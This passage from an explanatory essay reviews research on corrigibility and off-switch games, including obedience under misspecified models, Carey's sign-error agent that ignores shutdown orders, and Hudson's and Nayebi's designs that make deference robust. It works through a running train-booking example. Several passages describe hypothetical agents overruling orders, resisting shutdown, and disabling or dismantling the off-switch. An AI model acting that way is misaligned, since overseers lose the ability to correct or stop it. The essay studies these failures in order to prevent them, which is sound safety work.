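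According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. The seat example showed that simple agents can. This weakens Russell's case, because a prior doesn't have to be absurd to leave out one consideration. His 99.9 per cent also measures how good the outcome is, not how similar the objectives are. An assistant could be exactly right about Rosa's views on price, speed and comfort, know nothing about her fear of tunnels, and choose a route she would hate.

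But Yudkowsky hasn't shown that every feasible prior leads to disaster either. Someone can agree with him about the limit and still be hopeful if the limit is far away, or if research on human decision-making improves the agents' models quickly enough.

### Obedience when the model is wrong

An agent that follows orders for longer has more chances to notice that something is missing. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in every round, infers the person's objective from the orders, and either carries out the order or does something else. The paper compares robots that estimate the objective in different ways with one that always obeys, and measures how often each robot follows orders and how much value it produces.

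If the robot's beliefs about the objective are correct, departing from orders does no harm on average and can help. Suppose Rosa always wants the slow train but orders the wrong one 20 per cent of the time. An assistant that always obeys gets her the right train 80 per cent of the time, while one that has learned her objective gets it right practically every time.

The result reverses when the agent's model is missing a feature, meaning any property of the outcome that the reward depends on. In the earlier example, Rosa wants a seat, but the assistant wrongly concluded that she wants to save money. If she always orders the train with empty seats, obeying her is right every time. The assistant overrules her orders for the fast train, so it is right only 60 per cent of the time.

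Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models were missing features were less obedient than they should have been, while robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features were more obedient. Extra features probably increase obedience by giving the robot more ways to explain an order that would otherwise look like a mistake. Robots with extra features still produced more value than the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot a more complex model when in doubt, so that it errs on the side of obedience.

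They also found a way for the robot to detect a missing feature. A robot that adopts whichever objective best explains the orders so far should nearly always obey the first order, because it can usually find an objective under which that single order is best. If Rosa first orders a coach that is slower and more expensive than either train but has seats available, neither price nor time can explain her choice. The assistant would then be inclined to overrule her, which is a sign that its model may be missing a feature. In a method they call policy mixing, the robot carries out all orders for a trial period, then checks how well its model would have predicted them. If the model did poorly, the robot obeys from then on.

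*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that this check misses. Suppose the robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. When the person orders the good one, the robot's model predicts the order perfectly. After the trial period, the robot chooses that action itself and carries out the bad version. If the good version is shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders indefinitely.

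Carey's main example depends on a single wrong sign in the program. The agent can take a risky action or a safe one. A parameter $\theta$, which the person knows and the agent doesn't, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The real reward for the risky action is $2 - 52\theta$. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus.

| | Risky action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
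| Real reward if $\theta = 0$ | 2 | 1 |
| Real reward if $\theta = 1$ | −50 | 1 |
| Faulty reward if $\theta = 0$ | 2 | 1 |
| Faulty reward if $\theta = 1$ | 54 | 1 |

The faulty agent is uncertain about $\theta$ and knows that the person's orders are evidence about it. But it rates the risky action higher for either value of $\theta$, so her orders don't change what it does. In 5 per cent of cases, the agent has the faulty reward and $\theta$ is 1, and she loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. At best, the other cases add $0.5 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 = 1.45$, so the average is −1.05 and she would do better not to use the agent.

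Now suppose she can order a shutdown after the agent has chosen the risky action but before the damage occurs. The faulty agent expects 54 from continuing and 0 from shutting down, so it ignores her and the average stays negative. Its doubt about $\theta$ doesn't help, because the mistake is in the formula that contains $\theta$. Carey explains that the theorems about deference don't apply because they assume a correct posterior.

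A hard-coded override helps. If the agent has to stop when told to, the person can order the safe action every time and shut the agent down if it takes the risky one. She then gets a payoff of 1 in the 90 per cent of cases where the agent works and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But a faulty agent will avoid the point where she could stop it if it can find a way to do so.

Carey tries two fixes, and neither is satisfactory. A large reward for shutting down makes even the working agent shut down, so the agent is useless. The other fix gives the agent exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. The agent then stays within reach of the switch if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the switch if that would slightly increase its reward, for instance because the switch's parts are useful for something else.

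Carey invented the figures, and with the same payoffs the agent would be worth using if the probability of a sign error were below about 5.9 per cent. But the example shows that an agent can be uncertain, learn by Bayes' rule and still ignore a shutdown order. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious mistakes. The agent should also have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it.

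### Deference that does not depend on doubt

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to construct such incentives for almost any goal, right or wrong. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no reason to avoid changes to its goal, or shutdown, that people request through the proper channels. The construction has three steps:

1. With each action, the agent may accept or reject any update that arrives, and rejecting costs nothing. It therefore has no reason to pay for sabotaging the switch.
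2. For each action, the agent predicts how well its original goal would do in the long run if it took that action and rejected updates.
3. The agent immediately receives this predicted value as its reward, whether or not it really rejects updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. It cares about no later rewards.

If $Q_G(s, a, \text{reject})$ is the predicted value of action $a$ in state $s$ under the original goal $G$, the new reward is

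$$R_C = Q_G(s, a, \text{reject}) + \delta \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent accepts updates} \\ 0 & \text{if it rejects them} \end{cases}$$

In the earlier season-ticket example, suppose the assistant is certain that cancelling is worth 10, Rosa will stop it if she can, unplugging the switch subtracts 1 from the payoff, and $\delta$ is 0.1.

| What the assistant does | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
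|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead, rejects the stop | 10 | 10 |
| Goes ahead, accepts the stop | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplugs the switch, would reject a stop | 9 | 9 |
| Unplugs the switch, would accept a stop | 9 | 9.1 |

The assistant now goes ahead and lets Rosa stop it, although it has no doubt that she is making a mistake.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal assigns no intrinsic value to preventing updates. The agent also performs as well as before until someone sends an update, as long as its surroundings don't react to which goal it has. An extended version covers new agents that the agent creates, but it requires designers to know which actions create incorrigible agents, and every agent must be able to reject updates to all its descendants. Hudson also proves that the transformation removes the agent's incentives to tamper with its own goal, because the reward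 arrives before any change could affect that reward.

Hudson has tested the method only in two small grid worlds. In the first, agents had to cross tiles that might send a legitimate or an illegitimate shutdown signal, and could disable either kind. The transformed agent usually disabled only the illegitimate one, as intended. Agents trained in other ways, including one hard-coded to accept legitimate updates, almost never did. In the second, a legitimate signal changed which fruit an agent should pick. The transformed agent came closest to the intended behaviour, though a large reward for accepting updates also worked well.

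The transformation would make Carey's faulty agent obey a shutdown order, since a wrong sign in the original goal doesn't affect the bonus. The agent would no longer have a motive to escape shutdown, but it would still dismantle the switch if the parts were useful for something else. Hudson notes that the proper channels must therefore be hard to disrupt. The agent can also do permanent damage before anyone stops it, and accepting updates helps only if people know what to change.

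Nayebi, who proved the bounds on reaching agreement discussed earlier, also proposed a design in 2025 that protects the switch directly. It gives the agent five separate utility functions, or "heads", in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. They are weighted so that no gain on a lower head can make up for a loss on a higher one. For example, if the task can add at most 1 to the agent's total utility and ignoring a stop order subtracts 100, the agent obeys even if certain that stopping is a mistake.

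Nayebi proves that such an agent defers in a one-round off-switch game in which each side sees only part of the situation. For longer interactions, he bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned each head with a small error and plans slightly imperfectly. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate these priorities.

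The design depends on the higher heads being right. An agent with weights of 100 and 1 will ignore a signal if it thinks there is less than a 1 per cent chance that the signal is a real stop order. A sign error in the deference head would also be worse than one in the task head. But designers can define and test a stop order much more easily than everything Rosa wants.
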